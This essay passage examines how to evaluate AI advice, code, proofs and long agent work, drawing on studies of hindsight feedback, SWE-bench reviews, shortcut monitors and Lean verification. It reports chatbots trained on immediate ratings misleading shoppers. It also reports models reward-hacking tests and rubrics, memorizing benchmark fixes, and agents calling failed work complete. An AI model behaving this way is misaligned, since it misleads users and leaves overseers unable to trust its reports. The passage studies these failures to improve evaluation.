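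Llama 3.1, a larger language model with 70 billion parameters, played the customer, the world model and the evaluator. These are the marketplace results for the small model Llama 2, with satisfaction on a scale from −1 to 1.

| Feedback used in training | Satisfaction | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| Hindsight, simulated by the larger model | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| Hindsight, simulated by the chatbot's own model | 0.49 | 0.12 |

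As training on immediate feedback continued, satisfaction rose and true utility fell, and the same happened with restaurants and courses. By the end, customers would have been better off leaving the shop without asking anything. Training with simulated hindsight reversed the fall in utility, and it worked nearly as well with the weaker simulator. The improvement partly carried over to other tasks. On a set of tests for made-up facts, another small model scored 0.44 before training, 0.43 after training on immediate feedback in the marketplace and 0.50 after training with hindsight.

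Two hundred people then tried the marketplace chatbots, half with each version. Each person received a requirement, asked about the products and decided whether to buy. They rated the chatbot before and after learning whether their purchase met the requirement.

| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained with simulated hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
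| Rating after learning the outcome (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Purchases returned | 64% | 23% |

People rated the two chatbots almost the same before they knew the outcome. The early ratings of the chatbot trained on immediate feedback had no significant correlation with true utility (p = 0.47), so they were not useful for detecting that it was misleading people.

### How far simulated outcomes can be trusted

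All the feedback that trained these chatbots came from a language model. Liang and colleagues checked the model against 30 people in each of ten scenarios. It preferred the same chatbot as the majority every time, and its purchases matched people's 95% of the time. These results support using a model to simulate shoppers, but Bean and colleagues found a much poorer match when they replaced their participants with simulated patients. The simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, far more often than real people, and their scores on the different scenarios were unrelated to real people's scores. Patients are harder to simulate because the model has to leave out the same symptoms a worried person would, while simulating a shopper only requires comparing three products with a stated requirement.

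The outcomes were also very simple. The world model only needs the product description to determine whether a television has 8K. Nobody has a description of what will happen if a particular person leaves their job. Liang and colleagues accept that longer chains of cause and effect will need more elaborate simulations.

They argue that errors in the world model do limited harm because they don't depend on what the chatbot says, so the chatbot gains nothing by distorting them. This removes the reward for misleading the evaluator, but the chatbot can still benefit from existing errors. If house prices always rise in the world model, training will favour a chatbot that tells everybody to borrow more.

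Hindsight can mislead even if every outcome is accurate. Suppose insurance lowers a household's utility by 1 unit a year, and a fire, which hits one household in 100, lowers it by 200 units if the household is uninsured. Going uninsured loses 2 units a year on average, so the insurance is worth having, but 99 households out of 100 will find at the end of the year that they would have been better off without it. Under the noisily rational choice model with β = 1, an evaluator who sees one year's outcome will choose the advice to go uninsured about 73% of the time if there was no fire, and almost never if there was. Overall, the evaluator will choose it about 72% of the time, and a reward model trained on these choices would learn to score that advice higher. Unlike real life, a simulator can get around this by showing the evaluator a thousand possible years at once, about ten of them with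 a fire.

### Comparing with what would have happened otherwise

Training a chatbot with hindsight can still miss bad advice. In one case, a customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks at the lowest price. The shop had one for $950 and another for $770, but a chatbot trained this way told the customer that only the $950 machine was suitable. The customer bought it and later learned that it did have adjustable racks, but didn't discover the wasted $180 because they saw only the machine they had bought. Liang and colleagues also trained chatbots with full information about every option, which solves this problem in a shop with three products.

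Someone who takes advice to change careers never finds out how the old career would have gone. People also tend to ask for advice when things are going badly, and bad spells often pass without help. If people feel better a month later, they may credit the advice with a recovery that would have happened anyway.

*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) shows how misleading this can be. The researchers, working for the UK AI Security Institute, randomly assigned 2,302 people to nine groups and had them talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Eight groups discussed their health, careers or relationships with versions of the model given different instructions. The ninth talked about hobbies. About 95% of the participants came back two to three weeks later.

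By then, 75.6% of those who had discussed a personal problem said they had followed the model's advice. Over 60% followed even the advice that another model rated as high-stakes, so they hardly seemed more careful when more was at stake. When asked whether the advice had made them feel better, people who had followed it scored about one point higher on a five-point scale than people who had not. A company that surveyed its users a few weeks after giving advice would be very pleased with that result, but the same difference appeared in the hobby group, where 59.5% said they had followed some suggestion.

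The researchers also combined several questionnaires into one well-being score. Right after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem scored slightly lower than the hobby group, by 0.09. At the follow-up the difference was 0.02, with a 95% interval from 0.07 worse to 0.04 better. This shows no sign of a lasting benefit over a chat about hobbies. Giving the model personal details about its users raised the share who followed its advice from 73.6% to 77.7%. It also improved their well-being at the follow-up by 0.05 compared with users whose advice wasn't personalized, but they still did no better than the hobby group.

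The hobby group also talked to a friendly AI system and got suggestions, so the trial can't show whether either kind of conversation is better than none. Participants reported for themselves whether they had followed the advice. Three weeks is long enough to judge advice about sleep but much too short to judge advice about a career.

### How many people a trial needs

Good advice on everyday problems probably has a small average effect on something as broad as well-being, and small effects require large trials. To compare the averages of two equal groups, the number of people needed in each is

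n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² ≈ 15.7 / d²

where d is the difference between the groups in standard deviations, and the two constants reflect the same accepted risks of error as in the robot comparisons.

- For d = 0.5, n is about 63.
- For d = 0.2, n is about 390.
- For d = 0.1, n is about 1,570.

A difference of 0.1 standard deviations is small. If scores follow a bell curve, a random person from the better-off group has only about a 53% chance of scoring higher than a random person from the other group. The difference could still matter a great deal for a product with hundreds of millions of users.

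A study needs more people if some of them ignore the advice. If 75% follow it and only they gain 0.1, the difference between the whole groups is 0.075, and each group needs about 2,790 people. Researchers can reduce this number by measuring everyone beforehand, as Luettgau and colleagues did, and adjusting for the starting score. If everyone follows the advice and the scores before and after have a correlation of 0.7, each group needs about 800 people instead of 1,570.

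Two groups of 1,570 people would spend about 1,050 hours talking, at 20 minutes per person, compared with at most 43 hours for the T-shirt comparison. Bean and colleagues paid each participant £2.25. At that rate, paying 3,140 people would cost about £7,000, though a study with a follow-up would cost more. The wait is a larger problem than the money, because each comparison takes as long as the outcome takes to appear. A team that tests ten versions of a chatbot's career advice one after another, with a year's follow-up for each, will need ten years.

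For this reason, a trial works better as an occasional audit than as a source of training data. Liang and colleagues collected 11,000 simulated preferences for each task, and generating a full set took a little over two days. A trial of 3,140 people yields one comparison between two versions. It will also usually miss rare harms, as would watching a few robot runs. If advice seriously hurts one person in 10,000, there is about an 85% chance that nobody in a group of 1,570 will be seriously hurt by it.

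### Whose later judgement counts

The utility formula assumes that a person's preferences, θ, stay the same before and after the advice, but real advice can change them. Someone who takes a demanding job on a chatbot's recommendation may come to care more about status and less about free evenings, and will then sincerely say that the advice was good. Before taking the job, they might have been horrified by this result. The formula doesn't determine whether to rate the advice by their earlier or later preferences, and a more accurate simulation of the future wouldn't either.

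The agreeable models in the *Science* study raise the same problem. People who had talked to one were surer that they were right in the quarrel. If a researcher asks them a year later, they may still be sure, and may be glad to have lost the friend. The friend could give a different account, but a system that learns only from its users' ratings can't learn from it.

It also matters when people are asked to rate advice. Someone who takes advice to train for a marathon may rate it terrible in the third week and excellent after the race. Medical researchers partly address this problem by fixing the outcome and the date before a trial begins. Someone judging advice could likewise ask people at the start what they would count as a good result, and by when. If the advice is about a quarrel, they could ask the other party too. Making these choices in advance at least prevents the advice from changing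 the standard people judge it by, but reasonable people would still choose differently.

### Advice with quick, clear results

Some advice is nearly as easy to check as a robot's work. If someone asks a chatbot how to stop a tap dripping and it tells them to replace the washer, they will know within the hour whether the advice was good. They don't need a control group, because a tap that has dripped for a month would have kept dripping without the repair. A cook can likewise judge a recipe at dinner and try it again the next day with less salt.

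Much of the trouble with immediate ratings of advice like this comes from their timing. The company could ask the next day whether the tap had stopped dripping, instead of asking whether the answer was helpful as soon as it appears. The replies would be hindsight feedback based on real rather than simulated outcomes. They would still be a biased sample, because people whose repair failed are more likely to reply.

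A quick, visible result isn't always enough to judge advice by. A cold clears up within a week or so whatever the patient takes, so a chatbot that recommended onion tea would get many satisfied reports. Only a comparison with people who took nothing would show that the tea didn't help. Luettgau and colleagues cite some estimates that up to 20% of people who regularly use language models ask them for personal advice. Many personal problems, like colds, improve whatever the person does.

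A clear result can also be incomplete. If a chatbot's instructions for wiring a metal lamp leave out the earth wire, the lamp will still light up, and the person who followed the instructions will probably give them full marks. An electrician reading them would notice the missing step at once.

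## How to judge code and proofs

Many facts about a program are easier to check than anything a robot does, although the objection groups code with advice as hard to check. A programmer can restore a program exactly, run it thousands of times a second and read every line. But it may still take years to find out whether the program was worth writing.

Suppose someone asks an AI system for a function that takes the date a customer bought a one-year subscription and returns the date it expires. The obvious solution keeps the day and month and adds one to the year. This works for 1,460 of every 1,461 days, but it gives a customer who buys on 29 February 2028 an expiry date of 29 February 2029, which doesn't exist.

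| Question | Who or what answers it | How long it takes | What a "yes" can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it run? | The computer | No time at all | Wrong dates |
| Does it pass its tests? | A test suite | Seconds or minutes | 29 February, if nobody wrote a test for it |
| Does it survive review? | A programmer who knows the project | Minutes or hours | Trouble that starts when somebody changes the code |
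| Does it stay maintainable? | Whoever has to change it | Months or years | Code that is easy to change but does the wrong job |
| Does it do what the user meant? | The user | Anything from a minute to never | Whatever the user doesn't notice |

Each check establishes more than the one above it and usually takes more work, but passing one doesn't always mean passing all those above it. For example, a script that someone runs once and deletes can do exactly what they meant without being maintainable.

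The first two checks are faster than the equivalent checks on a robot. A tester who tries random purchase dates needs about 4,400 for a 95% chance of hitting 29 February, and running them all takes less than a second. The same number of 15-second robot runs would take 18 hours. If the function crashes on that date, the tester has found the fault. If it returns 1 March, the tester also has to know whether 1 March is right, which only the company that sells the subscriptions can decide.

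### Patches that pass tests but fail review

In March 2026 METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, published a study of how well passing tests predicts whether code will pass review. The study used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from open-source software projects. For each problem, a model receives a description and the project's code, then writes a patch, which is a set of changes to the code. An automated grader then runs tests that the model hasn't seen.

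METR recruited four active maintainers, the people who decide which patches a project adopts, from three of the benchmark's 12 projects. They reviewed 296 patches that five AI models had written for 95 of the problems, and 265 of these patches had passed the tests. The maintainers accepted each patch or requested changes without knowing whether a person or a model had written it. On average, the models scored 24.2 percentage points lower when judged by the maintainers than by the tests.

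METR adjusted that figure for the maintainers' own strictness and inconsistency. It also gave them 47 human-written patches that the projects had adopted, and the maintainers accepted only 68%. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68. If the maintainers would accept a model's patches for 34% of the problems, its adjusted score is 34 / 68, or 50%. A score of 100% would mean that they accepted the model's patches as often as the human ones.

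Without the adjustment, the gap is 34.9 points. Together, the two gaps imply that the models passed the tests on about 58% of problems on average, and that the maintainers would have accepted about 23%, or 33% with the adjustment. So out of 100 patches that passed the tests, the maintainers would have turned down about 60 without the adjustment and a little over 40 with it. METR summarizes this share as "roughly half".

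The adjustment assumes that maintainers reject good AI patches as often as good human ones. The 68% is also uncertain. It comes from a sample of 47, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 55% to 80%, and METR's error margins don't include this uncertainty. The 34% in the example would be adjusted to 62% (if the true rate is 55%) or 43% (if it is 80%). There would still be a gap, but its exact size is uncertain.

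Many of the rejections were for poor code quality, such as long-winded code that ignored the project's conventions. Others were for more serious faults, where the patch passed the tests but did not fix the problem or broke something else. METR also tried a more lenient standard, counting a patch as a success if the maintainer thought it was more than 80% of the way to being acceptable. The scores were still about half the test scores, so fussiness over finishing touches doesn't explain the gap.

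METR is cautious about its conclusions. Each model had one attempt and couldn't revise its patch in response to comments, as a human programmer normally would. Better instructions might have prevented many of the complaints about quality. The maintainers worked without their projects' usual automatic checks, although METR also told them to ignore missing tests, which favoured the models. The newest model was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, which is far behind current ones. METR found only weak evidence that the gap was growing from one model to the next, and that evidence disappeared when it counted only the models that had led the field on release. The study therefore gives no estimate for a model released today, and getting one would require asking maintainers again.

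Reviewers can only predict whether code will be easy to maintain. In the terms used for advice, this is a foresight judgement, and the study did not follow any patch to see what happened to it. Researchers could get a form of hindsight with little effort by adding a model's patch to an old version of a project, then measuring how much work it takes to make the changes the project actually went through over the following year.

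### When the tests are wrong

Tests can also reject good code. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems from the same benchmark that OpenAI's model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem. They found serious faults in the tests or description of 59.4% of the problems. Because the audit covered only these harder problems, the rate for the whole benchmark is probably lower, but the faulty problems it found make up about 16% of the benchmark.

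In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests were too narrow, requiring details that a correct solution didn't need. One test failed any patch that lacked a function called "get_annotation", a name that appears nowhere in the problem description. In another 18.8%, the tests were too wide. One problem came from a patch that had fixed three faults, and the tests checked all three even though the description given to the models mentioned only one.

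This seems to conflict with a study by METR, which assumed that a patch that failed the tests would also fail review. METR checked this on 31 failed patches from 27 problems and found a wrongly rejected patch for only one problem. Both findings could be right. A test that requires a particular function name will reject a correct patch that uses a different one, but the patches that models submit for hard problems may often be wrong for other reasons too.

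A model can pass a test like that by guessing the name or by having memorized it. OpenAI found signs of memorization. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible as written, and models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could each reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some problems. The projects are public, so their code was probably in the training data. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended a newer one, SWE-Bench Pro.

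OpenAI withdrew this recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, which estimates that about 30% of the new benchmark's 731 tasks are broken too. Some of the tests have the opposite fault and let incomplete work pass. Human reviewers chose this as the main problem for 9.4% of the benchmark, while a review by AI agents and a researcher put it at 4.1%. The best score had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If only 70% of the tasks are sound, a model that scores 80.3% must have passed at least a third of the broken ones.

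Song and colleagues found defects in the success checkers of about a third of the robot tasks they audited, so faulty checks are no reason to treat code differently from robots. Both kinds of check are easy to repair once someone finds the fault. A programmer can correct a test and rerun it on every saved patch the same afternoon.

### What happens when a model trains against the tests

A faulty test does more damage in training, because the model learns to produce whatever passes it. *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026), from the group that develops Alibaba's Qwen models, assesses a verifier by three properties. Scalability means that it uses few enough resources to be practical for training. Faithfulness is how fully its verdicts reflect what the user wants. Robustness means that its verdicts stay accurate on unusual work and when a model is being trained to get good verdicts. According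 to the Qwen Team, the usual verifiers each lack one of the three.

| Verifier | Scalable | Faithful | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests | Yes | Only in part | Fairly |
| A language model as judge | Yes | Yes | No |
| A human expert | No | Yes | Yes |

For its own training tasks, the team required every test suite to fail on the faulty code and pass on the original programmer's fix. Meeting this requirement shows that the tests can tell those two versions apart, but not that they would accept a different correct solution or reject a half-finished one. The team therefore had a model examine each task before training. The model was better at judging whether the instructions were clear than whether the tests matched them.

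Even well-matched tests check only the finished code. Some attempts by Qwen-Turbo, the model in training, passed because it had taken a shortcut, such as finding an existing solution instead of working one out. The team added a monitor that checks the record of the whole attempt and lowers the reward if it detects a shortcut. At intervals, a reviewing model searched recent attempts for new kinds of shortcut, which the team added to the monitor's list. The team compared training with and without the monitor on three benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified.

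| Average over three benchmarks | Trained without the monitor | Trained with the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Passed, no shortcut detected | 40.22% | 60.53% |
| Passed, shortcut detected | 28.57% | 0.56% |
| Passed in total | 68.79% | 61.09% |

Anyone who looked only at the last row would have picked the worse model. Late in training without the monitor, the share of passes stayed high while the share of honest passes fell sharply.

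The same monitor supplied the penalty and the measurements, so the 0.56% covers only the kinds of shortcut on its list. If the model had learned a new kind, the monitor would have counted those attempts as honest. The Qwen Team doesn't expect any fixed verifier to keep working as models improve, and concludes that developers must keep rebuilding theirs. Still, code has an advantage over a robot on camera, because a computer can record every command an agent gives and every file it opens. People thought the simulated hand was grasping an object when it wasn't, because the picture lacked depth.

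Tests are less useful for web pages, because a page can run without errors and still look terrible. So the team had a language model score each page against a rubric, a written checklist averaging about 26 items per page. The scores ranked eight models in nearly the same order as human judges did, with a correlation of 0.81 to 0.905. But they agreed with people on only 34% to 41% of individual comparisons, which is little better than guessing even if a tie counts as a third possible answer. As with robot judges, averaging over hundreds of attempts can make up for poor verdicts on single ones.

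The rubric was also open to reward hacking. When the judge scored only source code and screenshots of the page, models learned to write longer and longer code because it raised their scores. The team got better results, and code length stayed stable, when the judge also received recordings of a program clicking the page's buttons and filling in its forms.

### What users notice about their own work

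The Qwen Team calls users the most faithful verifiers because the goal is theirs. It collected conversations between a coding assistant and senior engineers at the company, and had a language model label what each reply implied about the assistant's previous answer. Excluding opening requests, 76.6% of the replies were neutral, 20.0% negative and only 3.5% positive. Satisfied users tend to go straight on to their next request.

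Training on these labels raised the share of tasks solved on one of the company's internal benchmarks to 28.1%, compared with 14.8% for ordinary training on the same conversations. On SWE-bench Verified, the share rose from 54.2% to 59.8%. So complaints from experienced users contain a good deal of information, but they cover only what the user notices during the conversation. An engineer who accepts the subscription function and moves on will leave a neutral label, even though the function may fail on a leap day such as 29 February 2028.

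Users can also be wrong about results that are easy to measure, such as how long a task took. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial run for METR, in which 16 developers completed 246 tasks in projects they had worked on for five years on average. Each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI tools. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, but the developers estimated afterwards that it had cut their time by 20%.

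The developers knew their projects well and could run their code, so they were well placed to judge the work itself. But they never saw how long the same task would have taken without AI. Similarly, people who take personal advice don't see what would have happened without it.

The slowdown itself is out of date. In February, METR (2026) reported on a follow-up that began in August 2025 and covered 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Ten developers from the first trial now took 18% less time with AI (confidence interval 38% less to 9% more). The 47 new recruits took 4% less time (15% less to 9% more). METR considers these results unreliable and thinks the true speed-up was probably larger.

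The main reason is that developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of those who did said they had held back tasks they didn't want to risk having to do by hand. METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Other developers ran several AI agents at once and switched between tasks while they waited, which made it hard to tell how long any one task had taken.

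The first trial had a milder version of the same problem. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, a participant describes withholding tasks that seemed too important or daunting to do without AI. AI may have helped most on those tasks, so the 19% figure may have been too pessimistic even at the time. This is a weaker explanation for why the developers misjudged the tasks they did submit, although some may have been thinking of their other work when they gave their estimates.

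The best check on whether AI tools save time becomes harder to run as the tools improve, because fewer people will agree to take part in the comparison. METR is considering shorter experiments with higher pay, and fixed tasks that it would set itself. It has also turned to surveys, which METR (2026) calls a "flawed but useful complement" to other evidence in a survey from May, because people struggle to answer complicated questions about quantities accurately. Users' reports are good evidence that a program does something they dislike, but much weaker evidence of how much time it has saved.

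### Proofs that a computer can check

Mathematical proofs, by contrast, can be checked by software. People, and now AI systems, write definitions, theorems and proofs as code in a programming language called Lean. When somebody compiles the code, a part of Lean called the kernel checks each proof. *An AI-Assisted Formalization of the Poincaré Conjecture* (2026) explains that a proof that passes this check is guaranteed to establish its theorem, so nobody has to read the proof.

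A proof covers every case, not just the ones a test tries. A programmer could define the subscription function in Lean and state that it returns a date that exists for every purchase date. The statement is false for the version that keeps the day and month, so no proof of it will pass. For a corrected version, one proof would replace the 4,400 random dates and also cover any other odd date nobody had thought of.

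Checking usually takes little effort, but not always. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about mathematics in Lean, describes checking Anthropic's Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which has 13 million lines of code. The blogger's computer ran out of memory, and the check went through only after Anthropic lent a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. By comparison, telling a 50% success rate at folding a shirt from a 60% one takes 770 attempts, and the answer can still be wrong.

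The checker is a program too, and the kernel has had at least one bug that undermined its guarantee, so it is sensible to run the proof through other kernels written by different people. *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (2026) cites such a check of the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which AI helped to find in November 2026. Six kernels accepted the proof, which uses only Lean's three standard axioms. Another program, Comparator, available from Lean's package index, compares a submitted proof with a separately written statement and a list of permitted axioms, so that a submission can't pass by changing the theorem or adding a convenient assumption.

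A model trained against such a checker has far less room for reward hacking than one trained against tests or human approval. It can't pass with persuasive writing or with a solution that works only on the cases somebody is likely to try, but it can still exploit a badly chosen statement.

### What the checker leaves to people

Lecture notes from MIT (2026) call this "specification risk": Lean can confirm that a proof establishes a statement, but not that the statement is the one its author had in mind. The Xena post gives a two-line example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem. It states that for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, with n at least 3,

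aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ

In Lean, the natural numbers include 0. If a, b and c are all 0, both sides are equal, so the statement is false.

This mistake is harmless because any attempt to prove a false statement will fail. A statement that is true but too weak is more dangerous. Suppose someone corrects the example by requiring a, b and c to be positive, but carelessly also requires c to be no larger than a. The theorem is now trivial, since aⁿ + bⁿ is larger than aⁿ, which is at least cⁿ. Lean will accept a one-line proof, and a reader who looks only at the theorem's name will think it settles a problem that took mathematicians more than 300 years to solve.

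A paper can come with Lean code that doesn't check its main result. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers at once. The Xena post counts 290 theorems with accompanying Lean code, and in about 38 of these cases, or about one in eight, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never claimed that it did. One paper proves a conjecture in algebra that had been open since 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary.

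Comparing the two statements is usually quick for a mathematician who knows Lean, but it takes much longer when the statement relies on definitions that Lean's standard library doesn't have yet. The company Axiom has a checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. To be sure the formal statement is right, someone would have to read about 5,600 lines of AI-written definitions. The blogger had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them all carefully. The strongest evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it, since a mistake in the definitions would probably have made the statement false.

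After a computer has checked a proof, people may still have a lot of work to do to judge it. OpenAI announced a proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the particles that carry the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined. A committee of five physicists and mathematicians examined the result. On 3 November 2026, they were checking whether the definitions and problem statements in the Lean proof matched the standard ones. In their statement of 25 November, *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) write that a computer can settle whether the formal proof is valid, but that it is much harder to tell whether it proves the theorem OpenAI announced.

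The formal theorem that OpenAI had offered as the test of its claim was "a bit too weak" to establish that the constructed theory was Yang–Mills theory. The committee wrote stronger tests, and the submission passed them. The mathematics was sound, but it took specialists to discover that the original test could not have shown this. Few people could have done that work, and more computing power would not have helped.

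The committee also found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work the construction relies on. A kernel can't detect this, because a proof's validity doesn't depend on who had the ideas. But mathematicians also want a paper to give proper credit, much as the participants in the cup study wanted the cup to arrive by a particular route.

Douglas and colleagues first planned to release the Lean proof only after validating it. They still think a short delay is useful, but have decided not to impose one until physicists have discussed the matter openly. On 25 November, they released all their remaining material from OpenAI, marked as unassessed. Anyone can now run those Lean proofs through a kernel before the committee has worked out what they establish.

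## How to judge long work done by AI agents

Some long work, such as the computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, isn't hard to judge. Judging gets harder when the outcome arrives late, or when there is no verifier and the only sure check is to redo the work. In those cases, greater length slows feedback, makes it harder to tell which step caused the result, and creates more chances for small errors.

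### What length adds

Testing a robot with two-minute attempts gives 30 results an hour. Projects whose outcomes take three weeks to appear give about 17 results a year if they are run one after another. To distinguish a system that succeeds 50% of the time from one that succeeds 80% of the time, a tester needs about 36 attempts with each, or 72 in total. Those attempts would take less than two and a half hours with robots and more than four years with the projects.

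Software is easy to copy, though, so a developer with enough computing power could run all 72 projects at once and have the answer in three weeks. A robotics researcher would need 72 robots to do the same. But parallel runs don't shorten the wait between revisions of a system, so a developer who wants to learn from ten rounds of outcomes still needs at least 30 weeks. Running projects in parallel also doesn't help with a job that can happen only once, such as moving a particular company to new accounting software.

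Errors also accumulate. Suppose a project has 50 steps, each with a 1% chance of an unnoticed error, and any such error spoils the result. The chance of finishing without one is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 60%, so about 40% of projects would be spoiled. Reducing that to 5% would require an error rate of about 0.1% per step.

Independent checks can greatly reduce the number of flawed projects. If a checker catches 80% of the errors at each step, only about 10% of projects will be flawed. Alternatively, three agents could do each step separately and continue from whatever at least two of them agree on. At any given step, two of them will both go wrong only about three times in 10,000, which leaves about 1.5% of projects flawed. Comparing only the finished projects is much less effective, since there is only about a two-in-three chance that at least two of the three are sound.

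These figures assume that the agents' errors are independent, but copies of the same model may all misread an instruction in the same way. If half of the errors are shared like this, about 22% of projects will be flawed no matter how many copies take part.

Neither remedy helps much with assigning credit. *Before the Rollout Ends* (Yao, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes two failed attempts to fix a bug. In one, the agent reproduces the bug and finds the faulty part of the program but doesn't finish. In the other, it browses unrelated files. Both attempts get a zero. A developer could find out which steps helped by rerunning the rest of the job several times from each one, but 20 reruns from each of 50 steps would mean 1,000 partial runs to understand one project.

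### How long a task agents can finish

METR rates the length of a task by how long a human expert would need for it, regardless of how long the agent takes. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR fits a curve that predicts a model's chance of success from the human time. The "50% time horizon" is the task length at which that chance falls to 50%. It measures difficulty, not how long anyone must wait for an outcome.

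Between 2019 and 2025 the figure doubled about every seven months. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) puts it at about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later. The 95% interval for Opus 4.6 is wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the model could do nearly all of METR's tasks. METR considered any estimate above 16 hours unreliable with those tasks. If the earlier trend continued from Opus 4.6, the figure for the best models would reach about 35 hours by the end of 2026.

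In November, METR published an update with longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) concludes that the capabilities that matter for AI research are also getting harder to measure. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that progress on some of them is still exponential, but models are weaker at tasks that need judgement than at coding.

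The trend in time horizons is more reliable than the individual estimates. In an earlier task set, METR (2026) had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and estimated the times for the rest. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that different ways of handling the human times changed the doubling time by less than 10%. However, a systematic error as large as the usual difference between one person's time and another's would multiply or divide the horizons by 2.3. Multiplying task length by the same factor doesn't always add the same difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes of human time. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

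A model fails half of the tasks that are as long as its 50% time horizon, so someone still has to check which ones it failed. METR can do this because it chose tasks it could score.

### Checking milestones instead of the finished product

*Multi-step SWE* (Zeng, Liu and Lin, 2026) tests how well agents build on their own code. The benchmark has 69 software projects, each a chain of 5 to 15 requests. In one, the agent writes an interpreter for version 5.1 of the programming language Lua, then upgrades it version by version to 5.5. The agent has two to four hours for each request and starts from the code it left after the previous one, including any mistakes. A hidden verifier grades the code after each request and usually retests earlier behaviour. A project counts as solved only if the code passes every time.

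Nine models attempted each project four times. Claude Opus 5.5 did best, passing 56.8% of the steps but solving the whole project in only 18.5% of its attempts. Thirty-eight of the projects were not solved by any model.

This result looks bad, but it is much better than independent errors would produce. If every step had a separate 56.8% chance of passing, an agent would complete a typical eight-step project about 1% of the time. Instead, passes and failures came in streaks. Across all the models, a step passed 70.2% of the time after a pass and 14.1% after a failure. Inherited mistakes would produce this pattern, but so would a mixture of easy and hard projects. To separate these explanations, Zeng and colleagues would need to start each step from a correct solution to the previous ones, which they leave to future work.

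Failures began early. Opus 5.5 had passed every step so far 54.7% of the time in the first fifth of a project and 19.2% of the time in the last fifth. For every model, this rate fell most steeply between the first and second fifths. A check after the first step or two would therefore prevent a lot of wasted work. A developer who looked only at the finished product could use up to 60 hours of agent time before learning that the project had gone wrong near the start.

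An agent's report that it has finished is a poor substitute for checking its work. Zeng and colleagues labelled a sample of 2,157 final reports and found that in 52% of failed steps the agent had called the work complete and mentioned no problem. Steps with such a clean report still failed 57% of the time, compared with 65% for all steps. Clean reports from Opus 5.5 were more informative (26% of those steps failed, against 43% of all its steps), while those from Grok 4.7 were almost uninformative (82% against 86%). Only 12% of failed steps ran to within five minutes of the time limit, so the agents were rarely short of time.

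The agents usually stopped when the public tests, or tests they had written themselves, passed. An agent that misreads the specification will write tests with the same mistake, so its own tests are not an independent check. In a project on web-page layout, the public tests included only two cases of floats (elements that text flows around), while the hidden tests included 22. Claude Fable 5.1 passed all the public tests but still sized floats wrongly. The runs that passed steps like this tended to compare the program with an outside reference, such as an official conformance suite.

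Milestones work well here because somebody has already written down the right answers. Lua 5.4 has a specification and a test suite, and experienced engineers reviewed every task twice. If a company asks an agent for a product that has never existed, somebody has to choose the milestones and decide what counts as reaching them, and may get either wrong.

### Predicting the verdict before the end

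Yao and colleagues try to get some of the benefit of milestones without anyone writing them. They stop several attempts at the same coding task after a fixed number of turns. A language model then scores each unfinished attempt on a checklist for that task, which might include whether the agent has reproduced the bug or tested its changes. A developer can train on the scores or use them to decide which attempts to continue. The two failed attempts that both got a zero would get different scores under this method.

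On SWE-bench Verified, picking one of Nemotron 3 Ultra's eight attempts at random solved 58.6% of the problems. Picking by the early scores solved 67.6%, and always picking a correct attempt when there was one would have solved 76.2%. A small model that learned only from unfinished attempts solved 51.6% of the test problems, compared with 49.7% for one that learned from complete attempts and real test results. The model that learned from unfinished attempts also used about half as many tokens.

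The training result is surprising because, for a given pair of attempts, the early scores agreed with the final verdict only 60% to 65% of the time, when chance would give 50%. Averaging over many attempts probably makes up for much of this, as it does with mediocre robot judges. But the checklists used in training came from comparing finished attempts whose verdicts were already known. The method therefore gets more use out of past outcomes, but it can't work without any.

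### Using a model as judge

A general-purpose model can also compare whole attempts without special training. When a judge gives each attempt a single mark, two very different attempts often get the same mark. In *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026) instead average all the possible marks, weighting each by the probability the judging model assigns to it. If the model gives a 90% probability to a mark of 5 and 10% to a mark of 4, the score is 4.9. With 60% and 40%, the score is 4.6. With single marks, both attempts would get a 5. Kwok and colleagues also use a 20-point scale, repeat the judgement several times, and ask separately about the specification, the output and any signs of errors.

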